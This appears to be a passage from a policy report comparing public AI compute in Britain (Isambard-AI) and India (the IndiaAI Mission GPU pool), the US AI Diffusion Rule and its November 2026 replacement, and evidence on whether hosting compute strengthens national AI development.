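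Britain's earlier public machines were much smaller than Isambard-AI. The first phase of Isambard-AI, which pilot users tried in 2024, had only 168 chips. ITPro's *Isambard-AI, the UK’s most powerful and sustainable supercomputer* reported that adding the other 5,280 would raise the machine's performance 32-fold. Those 5,280 chips fill 12 cabinets, and Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, says in TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* that one cabinet roughly matches the country's next fastest supercomputer. According to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* (2025), the whole machine is more powerful than all of Britain's other supercomputers combined.

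Isambard-AI is still small beside a private data center. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, it needs 5 or 6 megawatts. A private 100-megawatt site as efficient as the largest US ones would have about 110,000 H100e, or 20 times Isambard-AI's capacity. Developers have proposed about 8 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in Britain, according to the construction data company Barbour ABI, though they won't build all of it and much of it won't hold AI chips.

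### How British users get time

Most users apply through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's counterpart to the US National AI Research Resource. Universities, companies and public bodies can respond to its calls for projects. Assessors choose projects on merit, likely impact and fit with national priorities, such as healthcare and climate science. TechInformed reports that about 5% of the machine is reserved for the University of Bristol's own research.

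Start-ups have a second route through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that gives its portfolio companies dedicated access to Isambard-AI and help from the Bristol centre in adapting their software.

The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* counts around 1,000 projects in the first year and reports that every call was oversubscribed. If the chips had run every hour of that year, the average project would have received

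5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ÷ 1,000 projects ≈ 47,700 GPU-hours

The real average must be lower, since no machine is busy all the time. It also probably hides large differences between projects.

Many of the projects have little to do with frontier AI. A team at Bristol's veterinary school films a herd of 200 cows and trains models to spot lameness and udder infections early. Other researchers model air pollution across the country to within a square metre, look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in health service data, and test skin cancer apps for bias against particular skin tones. BritLLM's researchers can now train full-size versions of the British language model instead of scaled-down ones. Language models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish are under way.

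McIntosh-Smith told TechInformed that a latest-generation model would take "a few weeks" to train on Isambard-AI. That estimate is about right for DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company released in December 2024. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, an export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Isambard-AI could supply that many GPU-hours in 21 days if it ran nothing else. But the run of 5×10^27 operations that Colossus 2 could do in 100 days would take Isambard-AI more than 70 years.

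### The twentyfold target

The British government has committed £1 billion to expanding the country's AI compute capacity 20-fold within five years, according to TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know*. The full Isambard-AI machine passed this target on the day it opened if the baseline is the first phase's 168 chips. If the baseline is the full machine, the target is about 109,000 H100e, and nearly all of that capacity is still to come.

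The second reading seems closer to what the government means. In a passage reposted by the blog Zigzag Digital Associates (2025), McIntosh-Smith says the government's ambition for 2030 is at least 100,000 GPUs. The passage lists the next steps as up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027, and around £250 million for AIRR. The Edinburgh machine would have been among the world's five fastest in 2025, but such rankings measure 64-bit arithmetic, so they don't show how much AI compute it will add.

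The target looks affordable. The Sines expansion implies a cost of about $17,000 per H100e, at which another 104,000 H100e would cost roughly £1.3 billion. The price of an H100e falls with each generation of chips, so £1 billion may well be enough by 2029.

Even so, twentyfold growth in five years is 1.8-fold a year. If the world's stock of compute kept growing at its recent pace of 2.6-fold a year, it would grow almost 120-fold in that time. Britain could therefore hit its target while the public machines' share of world compute fell by five sixths.

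### What India has pledged and installed

India's government approved the five-year IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion), including ₹45.6 billion for compute. The Indian Express article *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* reports that the government doesn't fund the purchase of the GPUs. Private companies install them in their own data centers and offer them through a government portal, and the government discounts the price for approved users.

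Official totals mostly count GPUs that companies have offered. In February 2025, a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, said the first ten bidders had offered 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,461 were already installed. A second round brought the total to 34,333, which the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) called "national compute capacity". Weeks later, companies had installed only about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that two of the ten first-round companies, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not yet deployed any.

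Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* reports that the total had grown to more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026. The Mission's chief executive expected roughly 100,000 by the end of the year, but the latest bidding round is for only 10,000 more, so India will probably fall well short.

About three quarters of the GPUs in the first round were H100s or H200s. If the later GPUs are similar, the pool is equivalent to roughly 45,000 H100e, or 0.12% of the world total.

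### Prices and eligibility

Companies bid to supply each type of GPU, and the lowest bid sets the price. The first round's average was ₹115.85 ($1.33) per GPU-hour, 42% below market prices. The government then pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill, which lowers the average to about ₹65 ($0.75), according to IANS (2026). An H100 costs more, at ₹92 ($1.06) in July 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). International cloud companies charge $3.67 to $4.10 per hour for the older A100, according to a study by the Indian Institute of Science's Centre for Society and Policy (2026) that Amazon's cloud business supported.

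Start-ups, small companies, researchers, students and government bodies can all apply. The Centre for Society and Policy describes two tracks:

- **Small requests without a subsidy,** up to 5,000 GPU-hours and 50 GPUs. Senior researchers get these automatically if chips are free. They qualify with 150 citations or an h-index of 5, meaning five papers cited at least five times each. Students need an endorsement from an authorised institution, and start-ups need clearance from a government start-up centre.
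- **Larger requests and all requests for a subsidy.** A committee reviews these in batches. It judges the clarity of the project, its national importance, its social value and the team's experience, and decides both how much compute to grant and how much of the price to cover.

Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 came from government bodies, 76 from start-ups and small companies, and 27 from academia and researchers. By August there were 237 projects, totalling 9.318 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

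### Awards for Indian models

The government has also chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that others can adapt. The largest known award went to Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, which got 4,096 H100s for six months:

4,096 chips × 4,380 hours ≈ 17.9 million GPU-hours

Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts the project's cost at ₹2.47 billion, or about ₹138 per GPU-hour. That is almost exactly the lowest bid for an H100, which supports the estimate of 17.9 million hours. The award is nearly twice the official total for all 237 projects, so that total must exclude it. Outlook Business also reports that foundation models can get a 100% subsidy, but it puts Sarvam's subsidy at ₹987 million, or 40% of the cost.

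Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. An opinion piece in The Indian Express, *India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results*, calls them commendable but well behind the best. It argues that a lack of chips can't be the reason, since DeepSeek trained V3 on half as many in under two months. *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the government is still supporting Sarvam, which is now working towards a trillion-parameter model.

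Two other teams released models in November. Socket AI trained EKA-1, which has 26 billion parameters, on 7.5 trillion tokens. ZenteiQ trained models of 2 billion and 5 billion parameters on Google's TPUs.

A training award doesn't cover the compute needed to run the finished model for users. When Sarvam launched its chatbot, Indus, in February 2026, it warned users of a waiting list because its compute was limited.

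### Why the Indian pool is mostly idle

Only a fifth of the GPUs on the portal were in use in March 2026, according to Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026). In late October, the research firm Rhodium Group still found nearly 80% of them unused.

The awards are too small to fill the pool. Running for a year, 38,000 GPUs would supply about 333 million GPU-hours. The awards to Sarvam and the 237 projects total 27 million GPU-hours, or 8% of that. Isambard-AI has about an eighth as many chips as India's pool but can supply 48 million GPU-hours a year, more than those awards combined.

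Telecom Live blames slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Rhodium puts more weight on weak demand. India's large IT companies prefer global clouds, most of its AI start-ups build applications instead of training models, and those start-ups raised only $1.3 billion last year. But Sunil Gupta, who runs Yotta Data Services, the pool's main supplier, said in February 2026 that India's gap "was never demand; it was compute". The idle chips make Rhodium's account more convincing, at least at current prices and with the current approval process.

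Price probably explains part of the contrast with Britain. An AIRR award is a grant of GPU time, while a typical Indian project with 39,000 GPU-hours must still pay about $29,000 at the subsidised rate, which is a lot for a student or a small laboratory.

The British approach costs the government more per GPU-hour than the Indian one. Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build and will cost £75 million to run over five years. That averages £1.26 per GPU-hour across every hour of the five years, or about ₹146, which is close to India's price for an H100. But the British government pays the full amount whether or not anyone uses the chip, while the Indian government usually pays 40%, and only for hours that users take.

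Under that arrangement, the companies bear the losses from idle chips, and they have asked for help. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the government is likely to encourage the companies to sell capacity worldwide at commercial rates. Some of the pool would then count as hosted and owned compute for India but as available compute for other countries.

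The government also plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winners of the latest round and pass it on to users as they apply. Buying every hour on 10,000 GPUs for five years at ₹115 an hour would cost ₹50 billion, more than the Mission's entire compute budget. The state, rather than the companies, would also bear the risk of idle chips, as it does in Britain.

### Does Yotta supply over half?

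Computer Weekly's opinion piece *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley* says over half of the Mission's compute is on Yotta's hardware. It gives no source, and its author runs an AI infrastructure company in Abu Dhabi. Yotta claims a larger share, with Gupta saying in *AI infra is capital-intensive and complex*, an interview with Chowdhary, that roughly three quarters of the GPUs deployed under the Mission are Yotta's.

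Gupta also says that Yotta operated about 10,000 advanced GPUs at the time. That was 26% of the 38,000 then in the pool, so the claim about Yotta's share is wrong if it refers to all the GPUs companies have offered. Computer Weekly credits Yotta with more than 16,000 H100s, but even that would be only 42% of the pool. The claim is plausible if it refers to installed chips, because 10,000 would be 58% of the 17,300 installed in June 2025, though some of Yotta's GPUs run services for Microsoft and other private customers.

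Yotta's share may have changed since February, because it planned to expand to 40,000 GPUs within months and other companies have added chips too.

The dependence matters most for large training jobs. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s all came from Yotta. E2E Networks had all its promised chips ready on the first day, but it offered only 700 H100s, so it couldn't have taken over Sarvam's run if Yotta's cluster had failed. A project that needs only eight GPUs could switch suppliers more easily. An outage at Yotta could also interrupt Bhashini, the government's translation service, which moved there from foreign clouds in February 2026.

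For now, the tender stops Yotta from charging users more than the agreed rate. In later rounds, if few rivals can offer thousands of connected H100s, Yotta can bid a higher price or keep its best chips for customers who pay commercial rates. Its plan to list on the stock market gives it a reason to do so.

Yotta is an Indian company, so the government has more legal control over it than over a foreign cloud. But the government buys only usage, and can't decide what Yotta does with the rest of its chips. The government has ordered one system of its own, for a state data center in Delhi. It would provide about 1.1 exaflops. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, the system would have roughly 1,100 H100e, too little to replace a supplier of Yotta's size.

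### The pool beside India's private plans

Private companies plan sites with far more compute than the public pool. Yotta is ordering 50,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 45,000 GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). They would provide about 450,000 H100e, ten times the pool, at the chip speeds implied by Epoch AI's figures for Sines. Gupta says they will go into a 120-megawatt data center in Delhi that should open between May and August 2027. But if they use as much power per chip as the Sines buildings, they would need about 270 megawatts, so more than half of them would have to go elsewhere.

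The table assumes 2,200 H100e per megawatt for the planned sites, the ratio projected for the second building at Sines.

| Project | Size | Compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI pool | more than 45,000 GPUs | about 45,000 H100e | offered by 15 companies, mostly idle |
| Yotta, Delhi | 120 MW | 264,000 H100e | due in mid-2027 |
| Tata Consultancy Services, for OpenAI | 100 MW, with an option for 1 GW | 220,000 to 2.2 million H100e | OpenAI has booked the first 100 MW |
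| Reliance, Jamnagar | 3 GW | 6.6 million H100e | first 120 MW due in late 2026 |

Business Standard's *This Indian company is set to build a $2 billion AI hub* reports the OpenAI booking, and the market site Multibagg AI reports the Reliance plan. AMI Intelligence, a company in Hyderabad, has placed a much smaller binding order for 9,000 Vera Rubin chips, but even that order, equivalent to about 60,000 H100e, would exceed the pool.

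Indian users may get little of this directly. Rhodium attributes roughly 60% of India's data center capacity to hyperscalers and less than 13% to the kinds of data center that only Indian organisations use. The public pool could therefore remain important to Indian researchers even if its share of the country's hosted compute falls to a few percent.

### What a typical award can train

The average award is similar in the two countries. India awarded 9.318 million GPU-hours to 237 projects, or about 39,300 each, compared with at most 47,700 in Britain. Either amount would run 64 GPUs for about a month.

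An H100 at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.44×10^18 operations in an hour, so the average Indian award amounts to

39,300 × 1.44×10^18 ≈ 5.7×10^22 operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token of training text. A common rule of thumb is that 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. Developers often use far more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. EKA-1 used about 290 tokens per parameter.

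| Award | GPU-hours | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter | Model size at EKA-1's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AIRR project (upper limit) | 47,700 | 24 billion parameters | 6 billion |
| Average IndiaAI project | 39,300 | 22 billion | 6 billion |
| Sarvam | 17.9 million | 460 billion | 120 billion |

These sizes assume one successful run with no experiments beforehand, a model that uses all its parameters for every token, and only H100-class chips. A real team would probably train something smaller. Most teams wouldn't train from scratch, since adapting an existing model takes far less compute.

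Matching DeepSeek V3 would take as many GPU hours as about 70 average Indian awards provide. This raises the question of whether to spread compute widely or concentrate it. In Singh, *India's AI compute race*, Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India favours giving subsidised GPUs to "a few deserving players" because scale matters so much for frontier models. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, would guarantee a basic amount, with little paperwork, to researchers in areas such as safety and Indian languages, and would give start-ups more if they produce results.

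Britain can't do many large training runs while also supporting other projects, because a three-week run on all of Isambard-AI would stop about 1,000 of them. India has more capacity to do both. If 36,000 of its GPUs are idle, they could supply 26 million GPU-hours in a month, enough to train nine models like DeepSeek-V3. But 15 companies supply these GPUs, and only those with thousands of chips in one cluster could host such a run.

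## US export rules that limit compute by country

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government published in January 2025, would have limited how much AI compute most countries could host. British companies could have bought AI chips without limit, while ordinary Indian buyers would have had to share about 50,000 H100e over three years. The United States never enforced the rule. Its November 2026 replacement has no national caps and mainly restricts the compute that Chinese companies can rent outside China.

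### How US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Under the "foreign direct product" rule, a chip made abroad falls under US export law if its manufacturer used certain US technology, software or equipment. Nearly all advanced AI chips meet this condition. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a chip stays under US law after a foreign company builds it into a server. A shipment from Taiwan to Johor can therefore need a US license even though it never passes through the United States.

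Buyers can't easily avoid these rules by changing suppliers. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies had made less than 4% of the AI compute sold worldwide by spring 2026.

### Three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule required a license for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, with exceptions that varied by country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text.

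| Group | Members | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | the United States and 18 others, including Britain, France, Germany, Spain, Japan and Taiwan | none |
| Middle group | most other countries, including India, Malaysia, Portugal and the UAE | national cap |
| Embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | officials would normally refuse a license |

The cap was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. One H100e does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. The cap was therefore

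790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100e

Each country's cap was a single total for 2025 to 2027. Chips exported before 2025 and small orders didn't count toward it. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the limit for a small order at roughly 1,700 GPUs, enough for most universities and hospitals. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

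Much more compute could have arrived through companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, had approved in advance. Their chips didn't count toward the national cap (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). An approved company from a partner country could build in most of the world, but could keep no more than 25% of its AI compute outside the partner group and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the security requirements for this blanket approval were relatively straightforward.

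Companies from the middle group could apply for a separate allowance in one country at a time. It started at about 40,000 H100e per company in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027.

The rule restricted the use of the chips as well as their number. Approved companies needed further permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the partner countries, though they could run finished models there. The stated aim, quoted in The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), was to let buyers in the middle group develop models "short of the frontier".

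### One large facility under the cap

The first two buildings of Stargate UAE should have 253,000 H100e, about five times the national cap. The table shows how much of that the UAE could have hosted at the end of 2026 if nobody else had used any of the country's allowance.

| Owner of the chips | Limit | Part of the facility allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Company without BIS approval | 49,900 H100e | 20% |
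| The same, if the UAE had signed an agreement | 99,800 H100e | 39% |
| Approved Emirati company | 270,000 H100e | all |
| Approved US company | 7% of its compute worldwide | all, if it had at least 3.6 million H100e |

In the first case, one fifth of one facility would have used up the country's allowance until 2028. The finished Stargate UAE, with about 2 million H100e, would have exceeded the limit even for an approved Emirati company. A single US company would have needed 29 million H100e worldwide to own the site, more than anyone had, but several US companies could have shared it.

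The cap favored American owners more than it limited hosting. The five US hyperscalers had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. With BIS approval, they could together have put 7% of that, about 1 million H100e or 20 times the national cap, in Malaysia, subject to their other limits.

A fixed cap also shrinks every year as a share of the world's AI compute. The cap of 49,900 H100e was about 0.25% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be less than 0.04% by the end of 2027. The amount allowed under the hyperscalers' 7% limit would have grown with their total compute.

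For many countries, the cap would have been ample in the short term. India's entire public pool, about 45,000 H100e, would have fitted under it. Yotta's order for another 450,000 would have exceeded it. Even if Yotta had obtained its own allowance, the largest one available would have covered only about 70% of the order.

### The case for the caps and the objections

Data center developers look for cheap power, quick permits and tax breaks. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, observes that the countries offering these are not always reliable US partners or safe from Chinese influence. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave the example of Malaysia, which had been adding about 3 gigawatts of data centers over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of that capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The Biden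 administration wanted other countries to use American AI technology, but it wanted the most advanced training to stay in the United States and allied countries.

One objection was that the middle group included countries with almost nothing in common. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian think tank MP-IDSA, points out that Singapore, a trusted US partner, was in the same group as Yemen. The rule also split the European Union, with ten members among the partners and 17 in the middle group. A large gigafactory has at least 100,000 H100e. One of that size would have been twice Portugal's cap, but Spain could have hosted ten.

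The Diplomat objected that the rule would limit most countries to a fraction of one top US company's compute. In *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed called the rule a "global rationing system" and expected importers without approval to race each other for their country's quota.

Companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before then. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that Jeffery Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule while the agency prepared to formally withdraw it. BIS also promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports, and took 18 months to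 produce it.

Older controls stayed in force in the meantime. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, wherever they are, need a license to receive advanced chips. But renting the same chips from a non-Chinese owner generally needed no license, which left a large gap in the controls.

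### The rule of November 16, 2026

The new rule is meant to close that gap. It applies when a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data center outside the United States that gives Chinese companies, or others from embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. The supplier then needs a license. The threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100e

or about 0.13% of the compute at Nusajaya, the largest of the Johor sites. It is low enough to cover large inference services as well as training. Still, 760 H100e is not trivial. Running continuously, they could supply the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 in about five months.

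Splitting an order among several buildings doesn't avoid the threshold if the buildings work as one system. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the total includes linked sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently still rent just under 760 H100e at each of several unconnected sites, which would help somewhat with inference but little with training a large model.

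Suppliers must find out who a data center's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data center won't tell them, the law presumes that the suppliers know of a restricted use. According to Holland & Knight, a non-Chinese customer can also trigger the requirement if it trains models for a Chinese company. The rule can also affect chips already installed, because an operator needs permission before giving Chinese companies more than the threshold amount.

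A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. US officials think chips sent to these countries are unusually likely to be diverted to China. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries now subject to such license requirements, up from about 40. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

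### Exemptions and deadlines

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes a 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. It is unclear what happens to a data center that applies in time but has no answer by that date.

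US companies don't need the new country licenses if the exporters report their shipments every month. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the result as a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In Malaysia, US companies are linked to about 30% of the 8.4 gigawatts of power that data centers have contracted, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Operators of the other 5.9 gigawatts may need licenses for AI chips. An analyst at Macquarie Capital expects a slowdown but not a halt.

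The US exemption may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has recently talked about restricting US companies' data centers abroad, though it is unclear whether this will become policy.

Another exemption covers chips used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content. Operators must file a report to use it. TikTok's video feed might qualify, but a chatbot would not. How BIS interprets and checks this exemption matters a great deal because ByteDance is probably the main tenant of DayOne's buildings in Johor. Chris McGuire warned on the ChinaTalk podcast that a broad reading could become a very large loophole.

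The rule also does not cover data centers inside the United States. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

### How far the rule could set China back

Removing compute from a country whose supply is growing amounts to a delay. If China's compute for frontier training doubles every year, losing a third of it would set China back about seven months, because the remaining two thirds would take that long to grow back to the original amount.

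The rule could affect about a third of China's compute for frontier training, which is the share that comes from rented chips. ChinaTalk's model counts chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including rented ones, and calculates how much later China reaches a given amount of compute than it would have without the rule. The delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little more than a month for each additional 10 percentage points of the rented compute that the rule stops.

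The rule's effect depends on how much rented compute it covers, how many licenses BIS approves and how much compute Chinese companies get by evading it. ChinaTalk thinks nearly all the rented frontier compute it can see is covered by the rule. The table assumes 95% coverage and 1.1 months of delay per 10 points. Its approval and evasion rates are invented to show how the factors combine.

| Licenses approved | Evasion, as a share of the rest | Rented compute stopped | Delay by the end of 2028 |
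|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 77% | 8 to 9 months |
| 20% | 30% | 53% | about 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 24% | under 3 months |

ChinaTalk's main estimate is a six-month delay, which implies that the rule stops a little over half of the rented compute. If its rule of thumb holds across the whole range, the delay could range from zero with no enforcement to about 11 months if the rule stopped all rented compute. Uncertainty about enforcement accounts for about half the spread in its results.

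Enforcement may be weak because it is hard to trace the final user when chips pass through intermediaries such as Megaspeed, which is now under criminal investigation in the United States. Political support is also uncertain. According to ChinaTalk, a week after the rule came out, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive during a scandal over chip diversion. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, the agency that has to enforce it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before.

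A six-month delay in compute wouldn't necessarily set Chinese models' capabilities back by six months, because Chinese developers can learn from methods that others have already tested or train their models on the outputs of American ones. But they would still need many chips to serve those models to users.

If the rule cut off China's access to all 1.2 million H100e it rents, the compute available to China would fall from about 13% to 10% of the world total. Malaysia's share of hosted compute would not change at first.

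### Caps, licenses and deals

The United States has tried or proposed three ways of deciding how much compute other countries get.

| Method | Example | Amount allowed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cap | AI Diffusion Rule | about 50,000 H100e per country over three years | ignores differences between countries |
| Case-by-case license | November 2026 rule | whatever officials approve | developers can't plan around it |
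| Deal between governments | UAE agreement of May 2025 | up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year | depends on political relations |

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) puts the UAE deal at 500,000 chips a year. If those were GB300s, they would provide 1.25 million H100e annually, 25 times what the cap would have allowed in three years. Most of the chips were for American companies, however, and the deal didn't remove the need for licenses.

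A cap is the most direct way to limit the share of the world's compute that a country hosts, and a developer can check in advance whether a project will fit under it. But the cap would have to rise with the world's compute to hold that share steady. The Diffusion Rule left later increases to an annual review.

Licenses work better when the concern is a particular user. Officials can approve a Malaysian cloud company and refuse the same chips to a landlord whose tenants are Chinese. They can also block a project by returning the application without a decision, as BIS did with ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for H200s in Southeast Asia. BIS expects only about a hundred more applications a year under the new rule, but its processing times have risen sharply in recent years.

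Officials will consider how well each of the five newly listed countries controls exports and cooperates with BIS. This gives Malaysia a reason to police its data centers. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports the government's position, and the trade minister has said operators will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The United States could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

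No such factors apply to the licenses for data centers with Chinese customers, so a bank financing a new building in Johor can't tell whether its tenant will get a license. This uncertainty may discourage investment more than a known limit would.

Deals let the United States ask for things that a general rule can't easily require, such as the UAE's investments in American data centers. But they also reward bargaining, so a small country with little to offer may get nothing. The United States can also combine methods. According to the Federal Register, H200 sales to China are subject to both case-by-case review and a limit of half the volume sold in the United States.

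### The incentive to buy Chinese chips

Critics of strict controls worry that buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers. Egan argues that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and help create a supply chain outside US control. She notes that even close US allies have called for non-American AI compute, and China is putting nearly $100 billion into its chip industry through a state fund. She would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying plenty of less powerful compute to partners.

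Supporters of the controls can answer that China has few chips to sell abroad. Huawei's output for 2026 is roughly half of what Malaysia hosts, and Chinese developers want those chips themselves. The United States also discourages foreign buyers directly. Mondaq reports that in May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export law.

The November rule gives Chinese companies a stronger incentive than Malaysian ones to find alternatives to Nvidia chips. A Malaysian cloud company can still apply for Nvidia chips, and may well get them if it has no large Chinese customers. ByteDance may lose access to the best chips it rents and have to use more of Huawei's. That would give Huawei more revenue and more developers working on its software, but Huawei couldn't produce more chips until China's supply of high-bandwidth memory improved.

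The critics' argument gets stronger over a longer period. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei could make enough chips by 2030 to export some. A government that had spent years waiting for US licenses might then accept slower chips and worse software in exchange for a reliable supply.

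## Does hosting compute strengthen a country's AI development?

Developers who can use more compute usually build better models, but there is little evidence that having the chips in their own country helps. Countries other than the United States and China host about 18% of the world's AI compute, yet American and Chinese developers account for nearly all of the estimated compute behind notable AI models, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. The comparison is rough because the dashboard leaves out models with no compute estimate, and because many chips do work other than training.

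### Where the chips are and who builds the models

Malaysia hosts about 4.7% of the world's AI compute, but the most advanced models trained there probably belong to Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese companies steadily increased their training abroad after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025.

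Thailand may be a similar case. The White House says the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model there on Nvidia GB300 chips (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model at the time. These developers all have some compute at home, since China hosts about 10% of the world's total.

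Domestic chips don't guarantee a strong model either. Sarvam's models were well behind the best despite its 4,096 H100s in India.

The United States has both the most compute and the strongest developers. This is weak evidence that hosting compute helps, because successful developers also attract compute, and the two would go together even if the chips' location made no difference. SpaceXAI's predecessor built its Memphis sites to train Grok, and the American cloud companies could afford huge numbers of chips because they were already rich.

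National totals also don't show how much compute each developer has. In 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5 to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. It argued that capability depends on how much compute a single project has, so China could narrow the gap by pooling its chips. Data center counts are even less informative. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports from Stanford's AI Index that the United States has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, but its best model was only 2.7% ahead of China's in March 2026.

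### Supercomputers and scientific papers

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025), the largest study of compute and research output, uses records of more than five million scientific papers from 2000 to 2024. It identifies AI research with 203 keywords and supercomputer use by searching the acknowledgments, where researchers usually thank the center that gave them computing time. It counts a paper as novel if the paper introduced a term that later papers reused.

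The authors then estimated each group's chance of producing a novel paper, adjusting for the year, the researchers' institutions and their earlier citations.

| Methods used in the paper | Chance of a novel paper |
|---|---|
| Neither AI nor a supercomputer | about 5% |
| One of the two | 7 to 8% |
| Both | 16% |

Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't show that supercomputers caused the difference. The best researchers may be the first to get time on the best machines, and past citations measure only part of a researcher's ability.

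The comparison between countries is weaker evidence. Countries with more supercomputing capacity since 1995 had more breakthrough papers that used both AI and supercomputers, but large, rich countries tend to have more capacity and more breakthroughs anyway. The comparison also leaves out countries with no such papers, even if they have powerful machines. And researchers can use machines abroad. If a Portuguese team makes a discovery on JUPITER, the paper is credited to Portugal, although the machine counts toward Germany's capacity.

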